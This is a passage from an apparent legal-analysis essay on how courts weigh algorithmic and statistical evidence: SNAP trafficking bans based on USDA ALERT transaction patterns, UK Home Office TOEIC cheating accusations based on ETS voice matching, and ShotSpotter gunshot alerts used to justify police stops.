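The case concerned an 800-square-foot Somali grocery in Lewiston, Maine, whose owner added up purchases on a calculator. Over four months in 2015, the store made 205 sales of between $174 and $1,050, when the average SNAP sale in the area was about $45. On 51 occasions, a household spent at least 90% of its monthly benefits in under nine hours. The store processed 103 pairs of sales less than nine minutes apart, 21 of them within a minute. The owner said that customers bought expensive goat and camel meat and arrived in groups because few had transport.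 He lost the case because he had no documents to support this explanation.

Euclid Market, a store in St. Louis, later argued that the department should bear the burden of proof because it was the accuser. Grasz replied that the store had already lost its place in the program by the time it sued, so it was the party asking for a change. But the store had lost that place only because the department had acted on its own finding.

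The store must prove that it more likely than not didn't traffic. Many of these cases end at summary judgment, where a judge rules without a trial because no reasonable factfinder could decide for the other side. To get to trial after the department presents its patterns, the store needs enough evidence for a reasonable factfinder to conclude that it didn't traffic.

### The patterns at Brothers Market

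In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the permanent ban on Brad Brown's convenience store in downtown Los Angeles. It had 540 square feet, one cash register and no baskets or carts. Its most expensive eligible item was a $21.99 jar of instant coffee, and the store had two in stock. In *Brothers Market LLC No. 2 v. United States of America*, Judge Johnstone (2026) reviewed four transaction patterns that the department had found over six months in 2022.

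The first pattern was 649 unusually large sales, ranging from about $37 to $400. The store's average SNAP sale was $14.10, against $9.88 for convenience stores in Los Angeles County. Another 190 sets of transactions emptied or nearly emptied a household's monthly benefits in one day, while comparable stores in the area recorded six. One household spent $445.96 within minutes and had $1.15 left for the month. A government study had found that the average household takes three weeks to spend 90% of its benefits.

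ALERT also flagged 127 sets of rapid sales. In one, the store charged the same household $101.22 and then $115.36 within 17 seconds. Finally, 52 sales came to $99 or $100 and some cents, while nearby stores had between three and eight such sales.

These patterns aren't equally strong evidence. An average sale 43% above the county's could easily have an innocent cause. Brown said, for example, that residents of the women's rehabilitation center near the store shopped for friends as well as themselves. The gap between 190 depleted accounts and six is much harder to explain that way. The evidence from rapid sales hardly depends on comparisons with other stores. A basket worth $115.36 would have held at least six items even at the store's highest price, and the cashier had 17 seconds to handle it at a cramped counter.

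Brown said his register could hold a sale and resume it later, so staff could finish several in quick succession. That might have explained the timing, but he didn't say staff had ever done this for several purchases by one household. He also suspected that some customers resold the food they bought. His bank statements showed what he had paid suppliers, but not how much eligible food he had bought.

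His best evidence was 75 receipts, most of them for large sales. Only one matched any of the 52 sales at $99 or $100. That customer spent $80 on two boxes of Twix, $18 on half a dozen cream cookies and $1.99 on something listed only as "Jack". None of the receipts matched the sales that had emptied customers' accounts.

The ruling seems right on these facts, and the department might well have won even if it had had the burden of proof. But Johnstone gives no figure for how often honest stores produce the same patterns or how common trafficking is. The judges were therefore using common sense to estimate how much more likely a trafficking store was to produce the patterns than an honest one.

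### Reading the data without an expert

Brown's lawyers argued that under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, only an expert could say whether the patterns showed trafficking rather than chance, local competition or customers' habits. Johnstone rejected the argument in a footnote because a judge deciding the case afresh, like any factfinder, may draw reasonable inferences from the data, and because Congress had expressly authorised the department to consider transaction data.

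The second reason gives only limited support, because permission to use a kind of evidence doesn't determine how much it proves. The first is more persuasive for some patterns than for others. Anyone who has stood in a checkout line can judge whether a cashier could process two large baskets in 17 seconds, but fewer people know how much average sales normally vary between convenience stores a mile apart.

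Judge Selya was more cautious in *Alam & Sarker, LLC v. United States* (2024). A convenience store in New Bedford, Massachusetts, asked his court to stop letting judges infer trafficking from transaction data. He refused, but said his earlier ruling had not made raw numbers sufficient in every case, and that less striking disparities might not be enough without an expert. He compared a coin that lands heads four times out of five with one that lands heads ten times out of ten. A fair coin lands heads at least four times in five tosses about 19% of the time, but ten times in ten tosses only about 0.1% of the time.

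The New Bedford store made 158 unusually large sales in the first half of 2017, up from 14 in the same months of 2016. It also had 33 sets of rapid sales, up from none, while two competitors had two between them. Selya found this striking enough to require an explanation backed by evidence. The owners cited their larger inventory, but they couldn't show that they had sold enough expensive goods, and a larger inventory doesn't explain back-to-back sales to one customer.

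The coin is an imperfect comparison. A statistician can calculate how unlikely a result would be by luck, but luck is rarely an honest store's best explanation. The store may have larger families as customers, or a new line of frozen shrimp. The department used two competitors as examples of normal trade, but one had 59 large sales, more than twice the other's 28. An expert could have helped the judge decide how far outside that range the store's 158 was.

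### How much the store has to explain

Because one trafficking sale is enough for a permanent ban, several trial judges required stores to justify every transaction on the department's list. Euclid Market had 154 transactions on its list and no receipts for 59 of them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri accepted that the store's general explanations probably accounted for some of the sales, including a "you buy; we fry" policy under which customers bought raw chicken wings with benefits and staff cooked them. But it held that the store would lose if it failed to justify even one transaction.

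On appeal, Grasz rejected the every-transaction rule, set aside the judgment and sent the case back. He held that evidence can help a store by making a whole pattern less suspicious, even if it isn't about any particular sale. Euclid Market said it regularly sold bundles of meat and that orders of $200 to $400 were not uncommon. If the trial judge believed this, it could explain many large sales at once. The government had warned that stores would escape liability by explaining categories of transactions without justifying the individual sales, but Grasz thought trial judges could tell good explanations from bad ones.

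This is the better rule because the department itself relies on the pattern rather than on proof about any single sale, and the store should be able to answer in the same terms. Johnstone adopted the rule for the Ninth Circuit but required a store to raise a real dispute about each pattern. Brown never addressed the cluster of sales at $99 and $100, so he would have lost even if he had explained the other three patterns.

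### Where the thresholds come from

What counts as a large sale varies a great deal. The table compares five stores in these cases.

| Store | Sales flagged as large | Smallest such sale | Store's average SNAP sale | Average used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 649 | About $37 | $14.10 | $9.88 (county) |
| Lewiston | 205 | $174 | Not given | About $45 (local area) |
| New Bedford | 158 | Over $29 | $8.96 | $7.57 (county) |
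| St. Louis | 80 | $70.28 | $13.83 | $4.54 and $5.99 (two stores) |
| Winooski | 365 | $59.39 | $24.87 | $15.19 (state) |

The department says it takes a store's characteristics and stock into account, but an owner who doesn't know the formula can't check whether the threshold for her store was reasonable or how many honest stores it would catch. Even the department may not know where the thresholds came from. The Intercept reported that Douglas Wilson, a USDA analyst who had worked with ALERT for more than a decade, testified in 2017 that he had no idea who had originally set them.

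The owners of Central Market in Winooski tried to find out how accurate ALERT was. Their lawsuit alleged that the department had relied on a program that "arbitrarily determined" their sales to be suspicious. In *Timsina et al v. United States of America* (2019), Judge Christina Reiss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont allowed limited discovery, and the owners obtained written material on the department's methods and procedures. But she did not let them investigate ALERT's accuracy or validity, because she considered a challenge to the enforcement system outside their complaint. She later refused to let them question the officials who had analysed the data.

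Her main reason was the burden of proof. The question, she wrote, was whether the owners could show that they hadn't trafficked, "not whether the ALERT system is a reliable investigative tool". Even if the methods were unreliable, the owners would still have to meet that burden.

If a judge can see that a store took $397.40 from two households in about three minutes, it matters less how the department noticed. But the department also relied on its own view of what was unusual, which depended on its thresholds and choice of comparison stores. The Vermont average included CVS, Walgreens and Dollar Tree, although the department's own procedures emphasised comparing stores that served the same cultural groups. If many honest South Asian groceries would also have triggered the scans, the inference against Central Market would have been weaker. In the Lewiston case, Selya had counted it against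 the store that it didn't seriously challenge the department's methodology, but a store can hardly do that if a court won't let it investigate the methodology.

The owners could also point to their credit card customers, who had no benefits to sell. Some of them also made two purchases within minutes, including one of $151.17 and one of $44.61 on the same card. Reiss discounted this because it didn't explain each suspect SNAP transaction. Under the rule that Grasz later adopted, she would have had to consider whether it made the whole pattern less suspicious. The store might still have lost, because one household spent $411 there an hour after spending $159.77 at Costco and had 23 cents left for the rest of the month.

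The owners also cited Wilson's 2016 testimony in another case. He said that a pattern doesn't indicate that a retailer is committing fraud, and that investigators use it along with other factors. Those other factors seldom seem to clear a store. The Intercept reports that Gilda Torres, a section chief whose region included New England and New Jersey, testified that her office charged more than 95% of the stores referred to it. Every case that reached her from 2015 to 2017 ended in a permanent ban. Nationally, owners requested 1,283 administrative reviews in 2017 and won 20. These figures could mean that ALERT is very accurate or that owners can't meet their burden of proof, and nobody has published a validation study that would show which.

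### Evidence that has rebutted a pattern

A bulk grocery in Hawaii succeeded in a 2010 case that Judge Selya (2023) describes in *AJ Mini Market, Inc. v. United States*. The department had found that many households used up their benefits at the start of the month. The store showed that it restocked more often then, as it would if customers were really buying food. Its detailed receipts also showed that it carried more eligible food than the department had thought.

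The store in the 2023 case, in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, had 174 pages of receipts, but they added to the suspicion, and the store lost. Many listed most purchases only as "DELI", including single items priced at over $60, more than anything in the store cost. Others showed more than $100 of baby formula at a time, which was odd because most SNAP households qualified for a separate program that covered formula, and the store accepted that program too.

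Records have to show what the store sold, and ideally to whom. Johnstone lists other evidence that could help, such as inventory records, supplier invoices, proof of how customers shop, or a sworn statement from an owner who was present for the sales.

Invoices can also count against a store. At Euclid Market, the department's specialist added up purchases of eligible food and assumed a mark-up of 25%, then 35% and 40%. Even at 40%, the store hadn't bought enough eligible food to account for its SNAP sales in April, May and June 2018, let alone its cash sales. This comparison is better evidence than a high average sale, because it doesn't depend on how other stores' customers behave. If the invoices are complete and the mark-up is realistic, the store can't have had enough eligible food to make all those SNAP sales.

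Some owners have an innocent explanation but no way to document it. Porfirio Mejia, a grocer in New York, let regular customers take food on credit and pay when their benefits arrived. The Intercept reports that these payments of hundreds of dollars triggered ALERT. Store credit breaks SNAP rules, but it isn't an exchange of benefits for cash. A customer who settles a $300 grocery bill and one who sells $300 of benefits produce the same payment data, just as the two Robodebt claimants had identical files. Mejia collected more than 30 letters from neighbours, but his registers had printed only totals. He lost his authorisation and 35 to 40% of his income.

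### When the accuser has to prove fraud

Courts have treated statistical anomalies very differently in whistleblower suits. The False Claims Act lets a private party sue on the government's behalf over fraud against public funds. Integra Med Analytics, a data company, sued two hospital groups under the Act. Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people, pays hospitals more for patients with major complications, and Integra found that both groups recorded certain complications unusually often.

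Integra Med Analytics accused Baylor Scott & White Health, in Texas, of $61.8 million in false claims. A plaintiff who alleges fraud must state, in essence, who did what, when and where before getting access to the other side's documents. In *Integra Med Analytics, L.L.C. v. Baylor Scott & White Health* (2020), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit. Integra's figures were consistent with fraud, but also with a hospital group that had adopted new billing guidance sooner than its competitors. Medicare's administrators had said they saw nothing wrong with maximising payments that medical records supported. Other hospitals' rates were rising towards Baylor's, which fitted the innocent explanation. Integra also cited a former medical coder who described pressure to code unethically, but the judges found her account too vague.

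A second suit failed in the Ninth Circuit's *Integra Med Analytics LLC v. Providence Health & Services* (2021). Providence's hospitals had used at least one of three lucrative codes on about 17% of claims, against 10% elsewhere. The judges accepted, for the purposes of the appeal, that neither chance nor differences between patients explained the gap. They still ordered the case dismissed, because Integra hadn't ruled out the obvious possibility that Providence had become better at billing. Integra also used a crude threshold, labelling claims false if a hospital used a code at more than twice the national rate or three percentage points above it. If the national rate was 55%, a hospital that used the code at a rate of 59% would have had claims labelled false.

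Both courts said statistics could support a fraud claim when combined with specific details. Integra complained to the Supreme Court that it would have to rule out every possible alternative explanation, but the Court declined to hear the Baylor case in December 2020, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

Five years after the Providence ruling, the same appeals court required Brown to prove his alternative explanation. Neither ruling is binding precedent, and the cases differ in other ways. Integra's suits ended before either side had gathered evidence. Published government guidance supported the hospitals' explanation, while Brown had little beyond his own word. Providence's rate was 1.7 times the norm, a much smaller gap than the 190 depleted accounts against six in Brown's case. But Providence didn't have to prove anything, while a store with a gap that small would still have to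 explain it if a judge thought it suspicious.

### Whether the store should carry the burden

The best argument for the present rule is that the store has the information. USDA can't see what a customer bought, while the owner can install a register that itemises sales. Euclid Market had bought such a system but hadn't installed it. Stores also choose to join the program and agree to its rules. Undercover investigations can't easily replace transaction data. The Intercept reports that fewer than 6% of them found trafficking in 2017, though that could partly be because many of the stores were honest.

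But the department knows things the store doesn't: how ALERT selects stores, what happened to the other stores it flagged and which comparisons it tried. If the burden of proof belongs with whoever is best placed to know the facts, the department should have to prove that its patterns distinguish traffickers from honest stores. Expecting stores to keep better records doesn't help an owner who learns which sales matter months after making them, when it is too late to print an itemised receipt. A permanent ban is also a severe penalty for a store that loses its case because paperwork is missing.

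Courts could ask the store to produce its records and an explanation, but leave the department to persuade the judge that trafficking was more likely than not. Brown would probably still have lost then. The change would matter in cases like Mejia's, where the data fit two explanations equally well and neither side can prove which is true.

No appeals court has ruled that way. Selya held in the New Bedford case that a fresh hearing in court gives a store all the process the Constitution requires, even if the department's charge letter was too vague. But the owner has to be able to afford to go to court, and Mejia decided that a lawyer would cost too much. Grasz did not decide whether flaws in the department's procedure before it imposes a ban could shift the burden of proof at trial, because Euclid Market hadn't raised that constitutional question.

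## Voice matches as proof when the government must prove cheating

In British immigration cases, the Home Office (the interior ministry) has to prove an accusation of dishonesty, whereas American store owners have to disprove trafficking. Since 2014 the Home Office has relied on one set of voice comparisons to accuse tens of thousands of people of having someone else take their English test. In 2016 judges thought this evidence was barely enough to require a response from the accused. In 2022, with more information about the same comparisons, judges found the Home Office's evidence "amply sufficient" to prove cheating.

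From 2011, applicants for most student visas had to pass an approved English test. One of these was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), which was set by Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit, and run by independent centres. In February 2014 the BBC broadcast undercover footage from two centres. It showed paid stand-ins, known as proxies, taking the speaking test while the candidates stood aside, and an invigilator reading out the answers to a multiple-choice paper. The government then asked ETS how far the cheating had spread.

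### Searching for the same voice twice

The same proxies took tests for many candidates, so ETS could look for one voice under several names. The Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022) describes how software compared the recordings and human listeners checked each match. ETS marked a result "invalid" if it concluded that the same voice had answered for more than one candidate. It marked a result "questionable" if it had other evidence of irregularities, such as many invalid results at the same centre. The Home Office cancelled visas over invalid results. People with questionable results kept their visas, but had to take a new test and attend an interview if they wanted to extend them.

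According to the immigration appeals tribunal, the software had at one stage flagged 33,000 results as fraudulent, and listeners confirmed over 80% of them. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives a lower confirmation rate for the whole exercise.

| Stage of the review | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Candidates took the test, 2011–14, UK and overseas | 66,471 |
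| Software reported a match | 58,464 |
| Listeners confirmed the match | 33,735 |
| Listeners had at least some doubt | 24,729 |
| ETS's final verdict, UK tests: invalid | 33,663 |
| ETS's final verdict, UK tests: questionable | 22,476 |
| ETS's final verdict, UK tests: cleared | 2,222 |

Overall, listeners confirmed 58% of the matches. If the tribunal's figures describe an earlier stage, listeners must have confirmed fewer than 30% of the remaining matches, a drop that would need explaining. ETS eventually treated about 97% of British tests as invalid or questionable. Lord Willetts, the universities minister in 2014, calls that figure "implausibly high" in the BBC's *The English test that ruined thousands of lives* (2022), but says officials believed it.

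A correct match shows only that the same voice appears under two or more names. To prove that a particular candidate cheated, the Home Office also has to show that the recording came from her test and that she knew about the proxy, neither of which voice software can establish.

### How independent the listeners were

Two listeners checked each test separately. They could use more features of a voice than the software measured, and they rejected 42% of its matches, so they weren't simply approving whatever it matched. But this doesn't show that the matches they accepted were right. They were judging recordings the software had already matched, and the National Audit Office found that ETS had used no pilot or control group for these tests. ETS could have mixed in pairs of recordings that it knew came from different people and counted how many the listeners accepted. Without that check, nobody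 knows how often the software's wrong matches misled the listeners, as wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in the mammography experiment.

ETS also seems to have overruled its listeners in some cases. It reviewed the overall pattern at each test centre and moved some results into a different category. Its final lists had 462 more invalid tests than the listeners had confirmed, and the Home Office couldn't say how many results ETS had changed. If the lists are right, some people lost their visas partly because of how other candidates at their centre had behaved.

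The Home Office acted on the results for two years before it asked an expert about them. Five civil servants had visited ETS in 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in the technology. In 2015 Dr Philip Harrison, a speech analysis expert instructed for the National Union of Students, suggested that the software might misclassify 1% to 20% of recordings and that human checkers could be wrong up to 30% of the time. Half of the few recordings he had heard were too poor in quality for voice recognition.

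In 2016 the Home Office's expert, Professor Peter French, estimated that well under 1% of the people accused were innocent. He started from the 2% error rate in a trial on a different ETS exam, then reasoned that listeners who rejected 42% of the matches would have removed most of the mistakes.

Those two percentages are hard to reconcile. If only 2% of the software's matches were wrong, nearly all the matches the listeners rejected were correct. French thought that plausible, because the listeners were giving people the benefit of the doubt. But the software may instead have done much worse on these recordings than in the trial. Nobody could tell which, because neither expert knew what software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

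In 2022 the Upper Tribunal accepted a "false positive rate" of 1%, or possibly 3%. It credited the 1% to Harrison and the 3% to French, although the National Audit Office says the Home Office's expert relied on the trial. The Home Office took 1% to mean about 350 cases, so the figure is actually the share of invalid results that were wrong. At 3%, about 1,000 people would have been wrongly flagged. A judge who accepted the higher figure could still find against all of them, because a 97% chance of guilt easily meets the civil standard of proof. Only other evidence in their case, such as their own testimony, could clear them.

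### A case to answer

A party with the burden of proof must first produce enough evidence for a judge to find the accusation proved if the accused person did not respond. Lawyers call this the evidential burden. Once the accuser has met it, the accused person has to respond or will probably lose. The judge then weighs the evidence from both sides and may still find the accusation unproved.

In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal found that the Home Office had only narrowly met the evidential burden. The judges criticised its witnesses for knowing too little about voice recognition to judge whether the process was reliable. The tribunal also heard from the two people accused and believed them. Given the "multiple frailties" in the general evidence, it held that the Home Office had failed to prove dishonesty. In another case in January 2017, the Home Office's representatives conceded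 that neither ETS's verdict nor the expert evidence could prove by itself that somebody had cheated.

Many people never got the chance to testify, because they could appeal only after leaving the country. The Court of Appeal accepted this in 2015 but changed course in December 2017, in *Nabeel Ahsan v The Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Garden Court Chambers' *Migrants accused of cheating in English language test have in-country right* explains that people needed to give oral evidence to answer such an allegation, so an appeal from abroad wasn't an adequate remedy and they were entitled to challenge the decision from within Britain. The ruling was plainly right, since the two people in *SM and Qadir* had won because judges heard and believed them. But it came late, and by March 2019 the Home Office had forcibly removed about 2,500 people who had a TOEIC flag on their record.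 About 7,200 more had left voluntarily, though not necessarily because of the test.

### From thousands of cheats to one candidate

By the time of *DK and RK*, juries had convicted people who ran the two test centres involved. Staff at Universal Training Centre, where DK was tested, kept a spreadsheet in which 145 of 795 tests had a second name in brackets, apparently that of the proxy. A candidate with good English at New London College, where RK was tested, said a woman sat down next to her and insisted on taking the test for her.

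The tribunal reasoned that anyone would ordinarily need a lot of persuading that licensed test centres were faking exams. But the convictions had shown that some were, and that thousands of candidates had cheated, so the tribunal then had to decide whether this particular candidate was one of them. It accepted that general evidence can never prove an individual case unless everybody cheated. But such evidence makes the accusation more plausible, so weaker evidence about the individual can be enough to prove it.

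This is sound reasoning from a base rate, expressed in words rather than numbers. A voice match is more likely to be right if it comes from a centre where most candidates used proxies than from one where few did. But the base rate has to come from evidence other than the matches. The undercover footage, the spreadsheet and the eyewitnesses are independent of them, but the share of a centre's results that ETS marked invalid comes from the same software and listeners. A judge who treats that share as background and then adds the candidate's own match is partly counting the same evidence twice.

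Cheating was also not universal. The National Audit Office found that 92% of invalid speaking tests had scores typical of fluent speakers, which fits proxies taking the tests. But about 5,900 multiple-choice reading tests scored below the level required for study, which is odd if invigilators were reading out the answers. ETS had cleared only about 2,200 people. The auditors still concluded that large-scale cheating had probably taken place, but couldn't say exactly how much.

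The tribunal also clarified the burden of proof. Earlier judges had described the burden as swinging between the two sides, an "evidential pendulum" that the barrister Biggs identified as a continuing problem in *TOEIC 4 years on some enduring questions*. Biggs later represented the charity Migrant Voice in *DK and RK*, and the judges largely accepted his argument that the burden never moves. But they rejected his argument that the Home Office needed especially "cogent" evidence. They held that it had proved its case by a wide margin, and that a mere denial was very unlikely to defeat it. Although the burden stayed with the Home Office, a candidate who could offer only a denial was now in much the same position as a store owner without receipts.

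### Connecting the recording to the candidate

ETS began giving the recordings to accused people only in 2016. DK and RK both obtained theirs, and neither claimed to be the person speaking. The Upper Tribunal considered access to the recordings an important safeguard, because a candidate who recognised her own voice could show that the match was wrong. But a recording of a stranger's voice can't help a judge decide whether the candidate used a proxy or somebody attached the wrong file to her name, since either would explain it.

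The dispute therefore moved to the chain of custody, the record of who held the files and what happened to them between the test and the accusation. Bindmans' *TOEIC Common Documents*, a law firm's collection of case papers, includes evidence by Peter Sommer, a professor of digital evidence. He and two other experts, one working for the Home Office, agreed that ETS's controls were inadequate. Its procedures were designed to catch cheating by candidates rather than by test centres. The Home Office's data on the voice files lacked the candidates' identity numbers, which were usually based on their passports, so an important cross-check was missing. The audio files had also lost the original stamps showing when and where they were recorded.

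Sommer thought a session could include both honest candidates and cheats. Staff who only wanted everyone to pass might not have cared whether each recording ended up under the right name. But he couldn't point to an actual mix-up, and he told the tribunal that accidental errors were very unlikely.

The tribunal gave three reasons to doubt that the recording had been matched to the wrong candidate. First, ETS's system generated a unique number when a candidate logged in, and that number should have stayed with her recording and certificate. Second, ETS administered 50 million tests a year around the world and could hardly have kept that business if it regularly confused candidates. Third, fraudulent centres had good reason to be "extremely careful" to credit the faked tests to the customers who had paid for them.

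The unique number is the best of these answers. ETS's reputation is weak evidence about sessions run by criminals, and the Home Office itself contradicted the point about careful fraudsters. In a case the Upper Tribunal (2024) decided, the Home Office's data showed Ruhul Amin Khan taking the same test on two consecutive days, but he said he had attended only on the second. The Home Office suggested that the centre might have processed his fake test twice, because criminals don't keep proper records. It can't safely blame apparent errors on careless fraudsters while assuming that fraudsters were careful whenever the data look right.

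Khan still lost. The Home Office had also matched the entries to his passport number, date of birth and unusual three-part name, and he gave vague and inconsistent evidence. He said 20 to 25 people had been in the room, but the records showed nine.

ETS's lists also wrongly described about 6,000 people as UK nationals. Nomi Raja told the BBC that his record gave the wrong nationality and placed his test in Leicester, although he had taken it in London. A judge ruled that he had no case to answer. These mistakes suggest that the tribunal was a little too confident in ETS's record-keeping, though they don't prove that ETS mixed up voice files.

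### Candidates who might not have known

A candidate could be innocent even if the voice match is correct and the file is under the right name, because the test centre may have replaced her answers without telling her. This was the main issue in the Upper Tribunal's decision in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Varkey & Anor* (2024).

Varkey was a nurse whose TOEIC result came from the London College of Social Studies in June 2012. The voice on the recording wasn't his. His lawyers relied on Christopher Stanbury, a computing expert, who thought that at some centres candidates had sat the test in an open room while proxies took it in a hidden one, and staff had uploaded only the proxies' answers. An honest candidate at such a centre would have received a pass and noticed nothing wrong.

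There was some evidence that this had happened. A security review in October 2013 described two rooms taking the same test, with the centre uploading only the proxies' answers. ETS staff tried to reproduce the method and ran one session from three controlling computers, but each displayed a different password, whereas both computers at the real centre had displayed the same one. In January 2014 an ETS inspector wrote that his team was sure one London college had run a session from more than one controlling computer.

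The tribunal accepted that hidden rooms existed and that Stanbury's method was possible, but held that "an appeal is not determined on what is possible". In most of the known methods, the candidate had to be complicit. An email about the same London college also counted against Stanbury's theory, because its author said staff had refused to let his nephew take the test himself.

The evidence about Varkey's centre also supported the allegation of cheating. ETS had marked 895 of its 1,281 speaking tests invalid and the other 386 questionable. Inspectors visited in January 2013, and the director admitted that he had let people control the tests remotely. One inspector described holding a candidate's hand while words kept appearing on the screen, which no candidate could have missed. Varkey's account also had a serious flaw. He said he had first taken the speaking test on a Monday in May, but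 ETS ran that type of test only on Tuesdays and Wednesdays.

The tribunal had good reason to disbelieve Varkey. But its general reasoning is harder on a candidate with a consistent story, because even Varkey's own barrister accepted that nobody could say with confidence what had happened at test centres in 2012. The director's admission came from an inspection seven months after Varkey's test. If the Home Office has to prove that a candidate knew about the proxy, gaps in the evidence about how a centre worked should count against the Home Office, but the tribunal largely filled them by relying on what had happened elsewhere.

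Varkey's barrister also drew a comparison with Horizon, the Post Office accounting software whose errors led to false accusations against people who ran local branches. The judges replied that nobody had found similar bugs at ETS. That is a real difference, but the Home Office never had the access it needed to check ETS's verdicts, so the lack of known bugs is only mildly reassuring.

### How people have won

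By March 2019, individuals had won 3,714 appeals at the First-tier Tribunal, the lower level, and the Home Office had won 5,563. The individuals' 40% success rate doesn't measure ETS's errors, because many appellants won on other grounds, such as family life in Britain. The Home Office analysed its reasons for losing in only the first 385 cases. In 17% of these, the person had proved their innocence, and in 57% the Home Office had failed to prove cheating.

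The clearest wins came from the recordings. Shakil Rathore, a civil engineer with a distinctive stutter, spent three years trying to get his, and the BBC reports that the voice was unmistakably his. The Home Office withdrew its accusation only after he paid for an expert report. Another man waited six years for a court to hear his recording. The judge said the voice was obviously his and criticised officials for never comparing it with the recording. Two cases can't establish an error rate, but they show that both the software and the listeners could be wrong. People who had to leave the UK before 2016 had no recording to check.

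Abhishek Korgaonkar won his case without the recording of his 2013 test. When he asked for it nearly a decade later, ETS told him it couldn't supply copies after more than two years. A judge heard him cross-examined about his journey, the building and the questions, and believed him. He had also passed an uncontested English test in 2014. The Home Office appealed, arguing that his account was just a detailed denial. In September 2025 the Upper Tribunal (2025) upheld his win. It found that the voice evidence was overwhelmingly reliable in general but not conclusive, and that Korgaonkar had produced everything he realistically could.

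Success can therefore depend on how a judge reacts to a person's memory of an ordinary day many years ago. Korgaonkar's recollection of his journey helped him, but the first judge in Khan's case had treated Khan's precise memory of his breakfast and journey as a reason to doubt him. The Court of Appeal had also held in 2023 that consistent and apparently sincere testimony isn't enough when judged in isolation. Judges can reasonably reach different conclusions about different witnesses, but an innocent person can't know whether remembering more will help.

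The 2022 ruling still governs these cases. *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), the Home Office's guidance for caseworkers, which was updated in April, advises that overturning the ruling would take substantial fresh evidence. It adds that an individual can still rebut the allegation, but needs more than a bare claim of innocence. If a judge clears someone in Britain of cheating, that person generally gets six months' permission to stay and must then apply for another visa or leave the country. Someone who wins only on human rights grounds gets 30 months.

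## Alerts and matches as grounds for a stop, search or arrest

To win its cases against test candidates, the Home Office had to show that they had more likely than not cheated. Police officers can act on much weaker evidence, because stops and searches come before any trial and are meant to find out whether a crime has happened. A flag too weak to support a conviction can therefore justify stopping a car, searching a home or holding someone overnight.

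### How much suspicion the police need

Since the US Supreme Court decided *Terry v. Ohio* in 1968, police have needed reasonable suspicion for a brief stop, meaning specific facts that point to involvement in a crime rather than a hunch. Probable cause is a stricter standard. For a search warrant, it means "a fair probability that contraband or evidence of a crime will be found", the Supreme Court test quoted in *State v. Tolbert* (2025), an Ohio Court of Appeals ruling on a face match. For an arrest, it means facts that make it reasonable to believe that this particular person committed the crime.

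Judges have refused to define reasonable suspicion or probable cause as a percentage, but probable cause does not require that wrongdoing be more likely than not. A flag that is wrong more often than it is right could therefore, in principle, still support a search.

The closest older comparison to an algorithmic alert is a drug-sniffing dog's. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can supply probable cause if the dog has performed well in controlled tests, which the defendant may challenge. The justices preferred these tests to field records because nobody knows how many drugs a dog missed on the street. By that reasoning, police who rely on software should be able to show the judge a validation study. Prosecutors have seldom had to produce one for a gunshot alert or a face match.

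### Gunshot alerts

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, uses microphones placed around a neighbourhood. When several of them pick up a bang, software locates and classifies the sound. An employee then listens to the recording and confirms whether it was a gunshot (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *ShotSpotter data helped provide reasonable suspicion for stop*, 2020). Officers receive the location, time and number of shots, but no description of the shooter.

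Police in Peoria, Illinois, received such an alert just before 5 a.m. one day in 2018. It reported two shots at an address on North Ellis Street, and the system soon detected three more nearby. According to *United States v. Rickmon*, a case summary from the police training publisher Lexipol, an emergency caller also reported gunfire, several vehicles leaving and a man running away. The first officer to arrive saw only one moving car on the street and stopped it. Terrill Rickmon, a passenger, had a gunshot wound in his leg, and the police found a handgun under his seat.

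In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, upheld the stop based on all the circumstances together, including the alerts, the emergency call, the danger, the empty street and the few minutes that had passed. The majority doubted that a single alert would have been enough. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented because little besides its location connected the car to the shooting. The emergency call seems to have been better evidence than the alerts, since it independently confirmed the gunfire and also mentioned cars leaving.

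In 2022, three justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court took the view that officers need less suspicion to make a stop when the suspected crime is more serious, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). The danger of a shooting is a good reason to respond quickly, but it doesn't make any particular pedestrian more likely to be the shooter.

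*Bang!*, a law review article on these cases, criticises courts for deferring to the police when a stop was brief and the officer's hunch proved correct. Judges also see an unrepresentative sample of stops. They rarely hear about searches that end in release, because the person searched has no evidence to exclude from a trial.

In August 2021, Chicago's inspector general published figures that include the searches that found nothing. Police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%. New York City's comptroller reported similar results in 2024. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings, or 13%, and judged 47 unfounded. They couldn't tell what happened in the other 771.

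These percentages may understate the system's precision, the share of its alerts caused by real gunfire, because a gunshot may leave no victim, casing or willing witness. The company has advertised 97% accuracy, but that figure depends on police customers reporting errors, which they can't do when they don't know what caused the noise. The true precision could be almost anywhere between these percentages and 97%. The Innocence Project's *Foster Amicus Brief* (2025), filed in a Pennsylvania case, argues that alerts lead to evidence of gun crime too rarely for police to rely on them without corroboration. Requiring corroboration seems sensible before police stop someone, but not before they send a patrol car to investigate.

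The Chicago inspector general also found that some officers treated frequent past alerts in an area as a reason to stop or pat down people there. When officers do this, even unconfirmed alerts make them slightly more suspicious of everyone in the neighbourhood.

Chicago prosecutors once built a murder case around a gunshot alert from ShotSpotter. In May 2020 Michael Williams drove a wounded passenger, Safarian Herring, to hospital and said that someone in another car had shot him. Herring died, and police arrested Williams that August. The Associated Press reported that the key evidence was silent security footage of a car crossing an intersection and a loud bang that ShotSpotter had located nearby. The software first classified the bang as a firework, and an employee changed the label to gunfire. Prosecutors believed that Williams had fired inside his own car, although the company promises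 to detect only outdoor gunfire.

After Williams's lawyers challenged the method, prosecutors withdrew the alert, and in July 2021 they asked the judge to dismiss the case for insufficient evidence. Williams had spent almost a year in jail. Even if the alert had been accurate and admissible, it could not have shown who fired.

### Face matches

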